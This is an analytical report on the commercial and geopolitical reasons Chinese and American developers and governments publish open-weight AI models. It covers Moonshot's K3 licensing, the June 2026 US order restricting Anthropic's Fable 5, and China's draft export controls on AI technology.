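More direct testimony supports the idea that openness helps developers enter foreign markets. Zixuan Li said that American customers "just don't accept your API", meaning Z.ai's hosted service, because they need their data to stay in the United States. If Z.ai publishes the weights, those customers can run the model through an American host or on their own machines. One of the interviewers, Nathan Lambert of the American research institute Ai2, said this matched his experience. He would not be able to sign up for the hosted service at work, but he uses the outputs of several Chinese models when he trains his own.

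Some Chinese companies are equally cautious and won't send data even to Alibaba or Z.ai. According to Li, they usually ask for DeepSeek, and any contractor can install it for them. DeepSeek gains users this way, but not necessarily revenue.

Recognition abroad also helps sales at home. Li said the Chinese technology press closely follows what prominent Americans post about AI models, and Chinese businesses pay attention to a supplier's global reputation. Z.ai previously neglected foreign markets because it expected to sell directly to Chinese companies.

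Publishing weights doesn't remove every reason for distrust. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist interviewed in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), warned that users can't fully examine where such a model came from and might not know whether it sends their data home. Weights can't transmit anything on their own, but the software that runs them can. One standard way to load K3 uses a setting that lets code supplied with the model run on the user's computer. An expert can read that code, but nobody can yet interpret the model's 2.8 trillion weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour.

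### Other companies' computing power

Three days after announcing K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it was short of computing capacity. It published the weights a week later. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that publishing lets a developer benefit from computing capacity "that other people have invested in and built up". He thinks American controls on chip exports make this more attractive to Chinese companies, though they don't fully explain why those companies publish. The shortage can't have been Moonshot's original reason for publishing weights, since it had released those of Kimi K2 a year earlier.

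More than ten companies now offer K3, according to 华尔街见闻's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. Many of them add capacity by running it on their own hardware rather than passing requests on to another provider. DigitalOcean, for example, chose the machines and tuned the software itself, so Moonshot doesn't pay the running costs.

Moonshot tries to get a share of this business through a separate agreement that K3's licence requires large hosts to sign. A host counts as large if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months from all their products, not just K3. The technology blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot has already signed revenue-sharing deals with some smaller cloud companies. Outlook Business, summarising a Reuters report, says that Moonshot is asking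 Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. The talks are at an early stage, and the companies have yet to settle how Moonshot would check the number of tokens sold.

At K3's usual price of $15 per million output tokens, a 30% share of revenue would give Moonshot $4.50 with no running costs. Moonshot would earn more by serving the customer itself if its costs were below $10.50. But if it has no spare capacity to do so, it would earn nothing from that customer without the revenue share.

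The previous section's example assumed that rival hosts would push prices down, but they had not done so when K3's weights came out. Willison counted seven providers on OpenRouter, and most charged the same as Moonshot. 华尔街见闻 finds this surprising, because the hosts have different costs, but has no evidence that Moonshot sets their prices. Revenue sharing could limit discounts even if Moonshot doesn't set prices, because a host that gives up 30% of its revenue has to charge at least 1.43 times its running costs (1 ÷ 0.7) to break even.

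Contracts with hosts can also restrict customers in ways that the public licence doesn't. Databricks, which offers Kimi models on its data platform, forbids customers from using them or their outputs to build competing products. K3's licence contains no such rule, so someone who downloads the weights instead isn't bound by it.

A closed developer can also use cloud companies' computing power by licensing its model to them privately. K3's terms for large hosts are close to such a license. Publishing the weights also lets smaller hosts offer the model without negotiating, and lets users run it themselves.

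### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, the maker of a popular AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed this after users found traces of Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said only about a quarter of the computation behind the finished model had gone into the base. If that figure and Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for K2.5 are both right, Cursor added about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of its own and didn't have to pay for the quarter that went into the base.

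K2.5's licence, like K2's, required large commercial products to display the model's name. 王智远 puts Cursor's revenue at about $167 million a month, more than eight times the licence's $20 million threshold, and writes that Cursor's founder called the failure to credit K2.5 a mistake. Some Moonshot employees complained in public, but the company's official account congratulated Cursor. Its statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), said Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks under an "authorized commercial partnership". Moonshot didn't disclose how much it earned from Cursor's use of K2.5, if anything.

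Kimi's developer did get publicity, because news spread that a leading American coding tool relied on its model. When Cursor launched Composer 2.5 two months later, it named the base model at the start of its announcement. But Cursor kept its subscription income, its data on how customers used the model and the improved weights, none of which the attribution clause required it to share. This weakens the argument that developers publish weights to benefit from other people's improvements, at least when those people have a business to protect.

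K3's newer licence would treat the same case differently. Cursor would not need a separate agreement, because a coding tool with a built-in model doesn't count as a business selling model access. Anyone who uses K3 through a certified hosting partner is also exempt from displaying the name. If Fireworks were certified, Cursor could leave out the name and Moonshot would collect its money from Fireworks. If Cursor spent $30 of every $100 in subscriptions on hosting, a 30% share of the host's revenue would bring Moonshot $9. A company that ran K3 on its own machines would only have to display the name.

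A developer may not even get credit when another company builds on its open model. 王智远 reports that Thomson Reuters announced a model built on a strong open-source foundation, but that its technology chief named the foundation, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, only when an interviewer asked.

### Does it have to be the best model?

Developers can get many of the benefits of wide adoption from a model that is good but not the best. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that most corporate AI work doesn't require the smartest model available, and quotes an investor who expects open models eventually to handle 95% of business queries. Meinhardt and colleagues write that users liked DeepSeek's R1 and V3 because they were free, adaptable and good enough for many purposes, even though other models did better on some tasks. Qwen became the largest family of derivatives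 on Hugging Face even though Alibaba kept Qwen 3 Max closed. According to Chinese press reports cited by Cheung and Wang, the company was divided over that decision. The technical team wanted to publish everything, while managers put more weight on the revenue from selling access.

To be widely adopted, a model has to compare well with other open models. Cursor's founder reportedly chose K2.5 because it was the strongest base model the company had tested. In December 2025, 22 models from five Chinese developers ranked above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the best American open model, on a leaderboard based on users' votes. With so many better free models available, companies had less reason to build on OpenAI's.

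Reputation probably depends more on being close to the frontier. R1 attracted so much attention because it rivalled OpenAI's closed model, o1. Borrowed computing power also matters most for a developer's flagship, since that is the model likely to attract more customers than the developer can serve. Private licensing could replace some of that capacity. Developers may also lose little by briefly delaying the release of weights. Willison reports that Z.ai launched GLM 5.4 in November 2026 without its weights, which it plans to publish after "safety hardening".

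Developers would therefore lose less from a limit on the most capable open models if their open competitors had to observe it too. They could all still compete for routine work and for customers who won't use a foreign hosted service. A developer that held back alone could quickly lose users to the next good release, because switching models is easy.

Even a shared limit could be expensive, because the hardest tasks may bring in most of the money. Axios also quotes Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, as saying that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work. If all queries were the same length and open models handled 95% of them at one-fiftieth of the price, the remaining 5% would account for about 72% of spending.

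## Why do governments support open release?

Governments would have to enforce any shared limit on the most capable open models, but some of them want such models. A government can benefit from a model without earning money from it, and may care more about whether a foreign supplier can cut off its ministries or about whose technology other countries use.

### China's reasons

China's government supported open source before anyone was publishing large language models. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) traces this support to the 2017 national AI plan, which made open sharing one of four basic principles. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) identifies three recurring aims in Chinese policy documents: bringing more developers and companies into a shared ecosystem, coordinating technical standards,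 and relying less on foreign technology. In 2025, the State Council's "AI Plus" policy called for a thriving open-source ecosystem.

A more recent reason is China's shortage of computing power. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, which put it two years behind. In 2025 the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion.

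Publishing a model's weights saves other Chinese companies from repeating the training run, and outside developers pay for their own experiments with the model. But publishing weights doesn't provide the cluster needed to train the next flagship model. Jin and colleagues found that the best adaptations of open models repeatedly matched or beat the official releases on benchmarks. This advantage shrank as models got larger, so outsiders help least with the largest models, which are the most likely to have dangerous capabilities.

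Jin and colleagues also tested whether American restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards open models. They counted forks, the copies that programmers make of a public software project to change it. Around major US policy events, forks of the average China-linked language-model project rose by 0.143 a week, compared with 0.012 for US-linked projects. The difference is about one extra copy per project every eight weeks. The restrictions may not explain all of the difference, because ChatGPT came out less than two months after the chip controls of October 2022. OpenAI doesn't offer it in China, so Chinese developers had another reason to look for open alternatives.

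Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's advantage depends partly on how many AI developers already use its CUDA software. A rival that has a model's weights can run the model on its own chips, find where it is slow, and fix the software before customers start using the chips. At a Shanghai trade show in July 2026, Paul Triolo saw computing clusters from Huawei and four smaller Chinese companies, most of them labelled as ready for models such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). A developer could give Huawei its weights privately, so publication probably matters more to the smaller chipmakers, which have less to offer in a private deal.

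It is less clear how far Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's in training. *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Z.ai purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips, but Triolo writes only that it trained a version of the model on them. Graylin, who also attended the show, found that Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia-class hardware that they access through partners abroad. Liang has said it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

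Chinese scholars also argue that open weights protect the country's independence. At a court-sponsored roundtable, Gu Lingyun of Beijing University described them as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. Cheung and Wang explain that government offices, banks and the armed forces can run a downloaded model offline on classified data, and no supplier can switch it off. This is a reason for Chinese institutions to hold the weights, but it doesn't explain why the rest of the world should have them too, since a Chinese company could supply those institutions under a private contract.

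The Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei have pointed out that published weights are also hard for the US government to block. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

### Influence in developing countries

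Zhang and Xu also make the most explicit argument that open models bring political influence. They describe high-performance open models as a digital public good and predict that countries that adopt them will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting the rules alone.

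Chinese leaders describe their aims in softer terms. In July 2026, Xi Jinping gave his first speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which began in 2018. In the speech, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (Xi, 2026), he called on countries to encourage open source and sharing, and said that China aimed to provide international public goods. He also warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices".

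The day before the speech, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. According to Graylin, the reported members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Serbia, Brazil and Cuba, but no major Western democracy. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that many analysts see WAICO as a rival to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. Graylin thinks China does intend it as a competitor, but also that its programme of training and technical help overlaps so much with the United Nations' plans that WAICO and the UN could work together.

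Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier, and argue that WAICO mainly provides access to models, whereas the bank provided finance. Xi's speech gives little support for this. He mentioned open source once, as something to encourage. His specific promises were 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. None of these involved model weights. And while a development bank can refuse a loan, China couldn't easily reserve its open models for WAICO members, because anyone can download them.

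### What the Chinese state ordered and what companies chose

None of these policies required companies to publish their weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba was free to hold back Qwen 3 Max. This is good evidence that the government had given no general order. Z.ai opened its flagship after seeing how famous DeepSeek had become. Lim and Wen note that the openness of Chinese models fits Xi's message, though "not necessarily by geopolitical design".

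Leaders of Chinese AI companies told Graylin in July that they faced no government pressure to close their weights, and he concluded that commercial reasons mattered more than political ones. But executives who want foreign customers have a reason to play down the state's role, and a lack of pressure to close models doesn't rule out encouragement to open them.

The state is also gaining influence as an owner. Graylin describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and says its valuation depends on investors expecting state support. He adds that central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups, and that companies planning to expand abroad often resist.

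So far, the Chinese government has mostly encouraged open releases and declined to stop them. The evidence suggests that companies first found openness was good for business, and the government then made it part of its foreign policy. Cheung and Wang see the government's support as more deliberate and call it a calculated strategy. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the Shanghai report, writes that Beijing put more emphasis on openness after the success of DeepSeek-V3. The government can still change its policy, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls on some AI technologies. If it agreed to an international limit on open releases, it would have to impose that limit on companies that chose openness for their own reasons, though it would not have to reverse an order of its own.

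### American support for open models

The US government endorsed open models in July 2025, six months after DeepSeek's R1 came out. *America's AI Action Plan* stated that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and academic research, and therefore had geostrategic value. The Trump administration wanted the leading open models to reflect American values. The plan proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and help for small businesses that wanted to adopt open models. It let each developer decide whether to release its models openly. It also told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

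The argument behind this policy is that if the United States offers no good open models, the world will build on Chinese ones by default. Companies and universities would learn to use the Chinese models, write tools for them and then find it hard to switch. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) similarly warns that America's reliance on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

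*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) used software to search 21 million scientific papers for language models that were used in the research, not just mentioned. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single family of models, 22% used Qwen, 8.6% used Meta's Llama (down from 12% a year earlier) and 0.7% used OpenAI's gpt-oss.

But much of Qwen's success came from researchers in China. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Papers in the second group used other open models twice as often as Chinese ones, at 18.5%. Chinese models were not yet the default for scientists elsewhere. Llama's decline also suggests that lock-in is weak, so the United States could lose the lead in open models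 and later regain it.

By late 2026 the American government was encouraging open models while tightening its control over the strongest closed ones. The Department of Energy had started a Genesis Open Models Initiative, which Jin and colleagues cite as a sign of official interest in open models for scientific research. In June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to show frontier models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Officials had also considered restricting Chinese open models. These policies are consistent if the goal, which Trump summarized in September as "whoever wins AI, wins," is for other countries to use American AI, whether open or closed.

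### The June 2026 access order

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

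Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could impose the restrictions again.

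Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". Z.ai took advantage of the moment by beginning to roll out GLM-5.2 the day after the order and publishing the weights within the week. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the following Monday, and quotes analysts who expected the order to increase demand for Chinese open models.

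The available usage data only weakly support that prediction. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, collected developers' weekly shares of traffic on OpenRouter. The two combined rows below are sums of its figures. The Chinese group consists of Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
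|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 33.0% | 32.3% | 29.7% | 29.4% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

According to the article, GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. But the combined share of the five Chinese developers fell slightly, so GLM may have taken many of its users from other Chinese models. The table leaves out Alibaba and Moonshot. If they account for all of the unlisted traffic, which grew from almost nothing to about 5%, the Chinese share rose by around three percentage points. The zeros for GLM are also doubtful, because the article's daily figures imply a share between 1% and 2% before the order.

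American developers were already losing share on OpenRouter before the order. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June, or about one point a week. They lost another 2.9 points in the two weeks after the order, which is only slightly faster. GLM-5.2 would have attracted users even without the order, because it was new, cheap and good at programming.

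*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), a study of people who use Anthropic's programming tool, reports that many Fable 5 users switched to another of the company's closed models, Opus 4.8. That was the easiest choice because they could keep the same tool and account. The order clearly drew attention to open models, and it probably helped GLM-5.2. It is uncertain whether the order raised overall demand for downloadable models, partly because OpenRouter doesn't record what people run on their own machines.

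### Countries that cannot match either power

The order reminded most governments that they depend on decisions made in Washington. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop held five days after the order, argues that countries want enough control to act in their own interests, but that few expect to build everything themselves. It predicts that they will seek guaranteed access to foreign models and develop a fallback, which could be a domestic model or a modified open model from abroad.

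Singapore's national AI programme develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and a recent one on Alibaba's Qwen. Using open models spares Singapore the cost of training a large model from scratch, and Alibaba can't take back the weights it has already published.

Open weights protect a government from a sudden loss of service, but it still depends on someone else for new models, and Alibaba could stop publishing them. Mozilla found that the length of tasks closed models can handle was doubling every 5.5 months. If that rate continued, they could handle tasks about 4.5 times as long after a year (2 to the power of 12/5.5). A country that still had last year's model would fall behind by that much, unless another developer published a replacement.

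France has a leading AI developer, Mistral, and has supported it politically. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing strict rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. The final law exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risks. The French government's independence comes mainly from having a French company, so it would keep much of that independence if Mistral kept its weights private. Open weights also don't free France from American suppliers altogether, since Mistral uses Nvidia chips.

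The United Arab Emirates has its own models, modified Chinese ones and access to American technology. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi published the weights of its Falcon models in 2023. In 2025 a state-backed university released K2 Think, a reasoning model that its researchers built on Qwen, a Chinese model. The same year, the country agreed to host a large data centre with OpenAI and other American companies, a project that depends on US permission to export the chips.

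The June order didn't push every government towards open weights. Abdullahi (2026), in *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, reports that Austria instead asked the EU to look into bringing Anthropic to Europe. Moving the servers alone would not have helped, because the order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. Gordon writes that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. Governments that want the most capable models may still prefer a closed American one, even if they can't fully rely on it.

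The Stanford memo also found that discussions of AI sovereignty rarely focus on catastrophic risks. Many governments consider cyberattacks or biological weapons less pressing than dependence on foreign companies. They could see a proposal to restrict powerful open models as an attempt to keep them dependent. They would have more reason to accept it if it came with guaranteed access to closed models, but according to the memo, they probably would not trust an American guarantee.

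### Does using a country's model change a government's policy?

Soft power is the political scientist Joseph Nye's term for getting others to want what you want through attraction rather than threats or payment. If open models give China soft power, governments that use them should move closer to China in the standards they adopt, the technology they buy or how they vote. There is very little evidence on whether this happens. Researchers have mostly counted downloads, derivatives and scientific papers, which measure use rather than influence.

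WAICO's membership is weak evidence, because Russia, Cuba and Pakistan had close ties with China long before China published any language models. Votes at the United Nations are also hard to interpret. In his speech, Xi credited China with a General Assembly resolution on helping countries develop AI capacity. The Assembly passed that resolution by consensus in July 2024, half a year before R1 made Chinese open models famous. It had also passed an American-sponsored AI resolution by consensus in March 2024.

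American technical standards have so far also influenced Chinese developers. Moonshot, for example, makes K3 work with OpenAI's interface because developers already use it. Governments also don't have to accept the political values that a Chinese developer trains into a model. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that it had refused or had answered with the Chinese government's position. Most users won't retrain a model, so its built-in views could still affect public opinion, but more slowly and less certainly than Zhang predicts.

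An effect could appear earlier in chip purchases. A government that uses Chinese models might buy Huawei chips because engineers have already adapted the models to run on them. The United Arab Emirates hasn't followed this path. Its K2 Think model was built from a Chinese model but ran on chips from the American company Cerebras, and the country still wanted Nvidia's chips for its data centres. One case can't settle the question, especially as Huawei has few chips to spare for export.

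American companies have adopted Chinese models even as American officials considered restricting them. Fortune (2026) reports that Harvey, a legal technology company whose investors include OpenAI, built its newest model on Kimi K3, and that Thomson Reuters moved document-review work from Claude to a model derived from Qwen. Some companies may be reluctant to admit using Chinese models. Jin and colleagues found almost no references to Qwen or DeepSeek in US patents, though researchers at American companies cite them in papers.

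The use of Chinese open models can affect policy by giving companies a reason to oppose restrictions, even if they don't admire China or accept its rules. A company that would lose a cheap model under a ban has enough reason to lobby against it, and the same reason to oppose an international limit on open weights. Several signatories of the July 2026 letter in defence of open weights host Chinese models or build on them. Many also had open models of their own to protect, so the letter doesn't show how much the Chinese models mattered.

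## When do companies and governments stop releasing their best models?

A company can change whether it publishes its models even if its reasons for publishing stay the same. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Z.ai have each switched between open and closed flagship models. In October 2026, the Chinese government drafted rules that would require a licence for new open releases of the country's most advanced AI technology.

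### A condition for release

The motives discussed so far can be combined into one condition. It is a simplification made for this purpose, not a result from the literature. A developer publishes a model if

A + C > S + R + L

A is the gain from wide adoption, including reputation and recruits, and C is the gain from cheaper complements. S is the profit from selling access that the developer loses, R is the cost of helping rivals, and L is the expected cost of lawsuits and government penalties.

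S depends mainly on how much better the model is than the best open one. Suppose a million customers would each pay $10 a year for every point by which a closed model beats the best open model on some index, and that A + C is worth $50 million to any developer. Ignore R and L for now. A follower whose new model is two points ahead of the open models would give up $20 million by publishing, so it publishes, while a leader twelve points ahead would give up $120 million and keeps its model closed. At a lead of five points, the lost revenue equals the $50 million gained from publishing.

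The follower's release also reduces what other developers can earn. The best free model is now two points better, so the leader can earn only $100 million, even though it has published nothing. A developer that was level with the follower can no longer charge for its model, so it loses nothing by publishing too. One release can therefore lead to others. Some evidence suggests that customers do switch in this way. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that the split between open and closed models in one marketplace shifts with their relative prices and capabilities.

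R also discourages leaders from releasing weights more than it discourages followers. A leader's weights give competitors a model they couldn't yet build, while companies that are ahead have little use for a follower's weights.

A developer can lose only the sales it has enough computers to serve. If the leader in the example could serve only 300,000 customers, publishing would cost it $36 million, and it would publish. If the licence also required hosting companies to share enough revenue to recover 30% of the lost sales, the break-even lead would rise from 5 points to about 7.1 (50 ÷ (10 × 0.7)).

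Nobody can measure A precisely, so it is easy to explain any decision afterwards by assuming a convenient value. But the condition suggests some patterns we can test. If it holds, we should see developers close their models as they pull ahead of open ones and release the weights as they lose that lead. They should also have little reason to protect an old model once a free one matches it.

### OpenAI and Meta

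OpenAI's early history fits the condition fairly well. It delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model in 2019 because of possible misuse, which belongs under L, and released it that November after saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. When it offered GPT-3 only through a programming interface in June 2020, it gave commercial reasons too. It said that selling access would help pay for research and that few outsiders could afford to run such a large model. It also said that an interface made it easier to respond to misuse. By March 2023, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons to withhold even the size of GPT-4.

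OpenAI returned to open weights after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Within two weeks, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, though he said that not all his colleagues agreed and that open source wasn't the company's top priority. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August and lost few sales to them because its closed model, GPT-5, was much better.

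But OpenAI had owned many second-rate models since 2019 without publishing any comparable language model. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) observes that American AI companies keep even their trailing models closed. The condition is consistent with this only if publishing an old model brings almost no adoption, because better free models exist, and still carries some risk. For example, old weights might reveal techniques the company still uses. That is plausible, but it means falling behind the open models isn't enough to make a company publish.

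Meta is a weaker fit for the idea that developers become more open when they fall behind. It published Llama models from 2023 to 2025, when it had little revenue from selling model access that release could reduce. Mark Zuckerberg always kept the option to stop. He said in April 2024 that Meta would not publish a model if a change in its abilities made release irresponsible, and in July 2025 that superintelligence would require care about what to open. Meta then kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, after its models had fallen behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

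Safety is a weak explanation for the closure, because four months later Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a more advanced version. Meta may have kept Muse Spark closed because it hoped to sell the model, then changed its mind when the model wasn't good enough. It may also have closed the model because it had seen how much Llama helped its Chinese competitors. Both explanations are guesses. The plan to reopen fits the condition better than the decision to close.

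### Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot

When Alibaba kept Qwen 3 Max closed, its technical staff and managers disagreed about whether A was larger than S. Chinese media reported the dispute in January 2026, and Cheung and Wang write that it may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer.

Alibaba's release of Qwen 3.8-Max under a restrictive licence later in 2026 looks like a compromise. Anyone can study the model or experiment with it, and Alibaba keeps more of the paying customers. Classifying companies as either open or closed would miss compromises like this.

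Like Meta, ByteDance earns most of its money from advertising and consumer apps, but it keeps its flagship Doubao models closed. Under the theory of complements, we would expect it to release them. ByteDance may have less to gain from adoption because its Doubao chatbot already has a huge audience in China. It did publish the weights of Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, in August 2025, so it isn't opposed to open weights in general.

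Moonshot is the hardest case for the pattern Habibi found, because it has kept publishing its weights while taking the lead among open models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index when Moonshot announced it in October. OpenAI has since released a stronger model, but K3.1 Pro was clearly good enough to sell.

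A shortage of computing power probably explains part of Moonshot's decision to publish K3. The company had to turn away new subscribers in July, so it couldn't have served all the customers it gave up by publishing. K3's licence also lets Moonshot seek payment from large hosts. If the shortage did play a part, Moonshot should become more reluctant to publish as it acquires more chips, and American chip controls have the side effect of keeping Chinese models open.

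Developers can also lower L without closing a model, for example by removing hacking material from the training data, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. Z.ai's delay in publishing GLM 5.4 may serve the same purpose, but it also gives the company a period of exclusive sales, so it isn't clear how much safety motivated the delay.

Government penalties don't always discourage openness. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's two best models. According to NCUSCR, an American non-profit that promotes exchange with China, this was the first time any government had treated a frontier model itself as a controlled item. Because those models were closed, the order gave customers a reason to prefer open ones.

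### The Chinese ministry's talks with developers

On 7 July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also raised the idea of making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compares the proposed controls to the American order against Anthropic, and attributes them to growing concern in Beijing about what the models could do in cyberattacks.

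Xi Jinping encouraged open source in his Shanghai speech ten days later, and Moonshot uploaded K3's weights on 27 July. Some observers concluded that Beijing had chosen openness, but Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them. Xi presented four views on AI, calling for openness in the first and for security and control in the second. He also asked for better measures against loss of control. The government could have stopped K3's release, so officials evidently didn't consider the risk unacceptable.

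Chinese legal scholars had meanwhile been proposing tiered release, which would leave weaker models free and put stronger ones under review or a ban on publication. The most detailed version came from Chen Bing of Nankai University, at a roundtable organised by a court in May:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose open technology would only have to file paperwork.
- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls.
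- Developers would not normally publish core technology with a bearing on national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, has proposed a list of abilities that would bar a model's publication altogether. It would cover any model whose weights could be used to work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or to find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the second item would rule out most good programming models, since finding flaws is part of programming well.

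A senior engineer at Z.ai who saw no need for new rules told Cheung and Wang in July that publishing the largest models changed little. The engineer said that few people had the hardware to run them on a scale that could threaten China, and that the United States had the hardware but already had better models. People without the hardware can use hosting companies, though the argument does apply to attackers who need to avoid being monitored.

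### Announcement No. 48

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The commerce ministry invited comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026). Fourteen of the 40 would be banned from export entirely. The ministry can license exports of restricted technologies.

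The article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026), from the Chinese magazine 南风窗, explains the technical criteria in the annex. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if it met any one of three tests:

- The model took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The draft also restricts models trained on data that China classes as important, and bans the export of those trained on its more sensitive "core data". Separate tests apply to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. One covers technology for coordinating at least 60 agents at once, if the group meets certain standards of speed and consistency.

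Of the three tests for large models, the parameter count covers the most obvious cases. The compute test probably covers few Chinese models today. By a common approximation, training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Kimi K3 activates 104 billion parameters per token, so it would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP (10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹)). That is roughly ten times what Moonshot reported using for Kimi K2. Later stages of training add to the total, but probably not enough to close that gap.

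荣智慧 applied the tests to four well-known models:

| Model | Parameters | Test met | Weights already public? | Restricted under the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Yes | No |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Size | Yes | Not the open version |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top ten | Yes | No |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Size | No | Yes |

Three of the four are exempt because the ministries do not restrict technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The exemption is partly practical, since no licence could recall K3's weights.

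The exemption doesn't cover unpublished models. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a published Q&A, the ministry's spokesperson said that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licences and similar conveniences. Developers could basically export as soon as they had reported it. A new open release would therefore come under the controls, but with a very light procedure.

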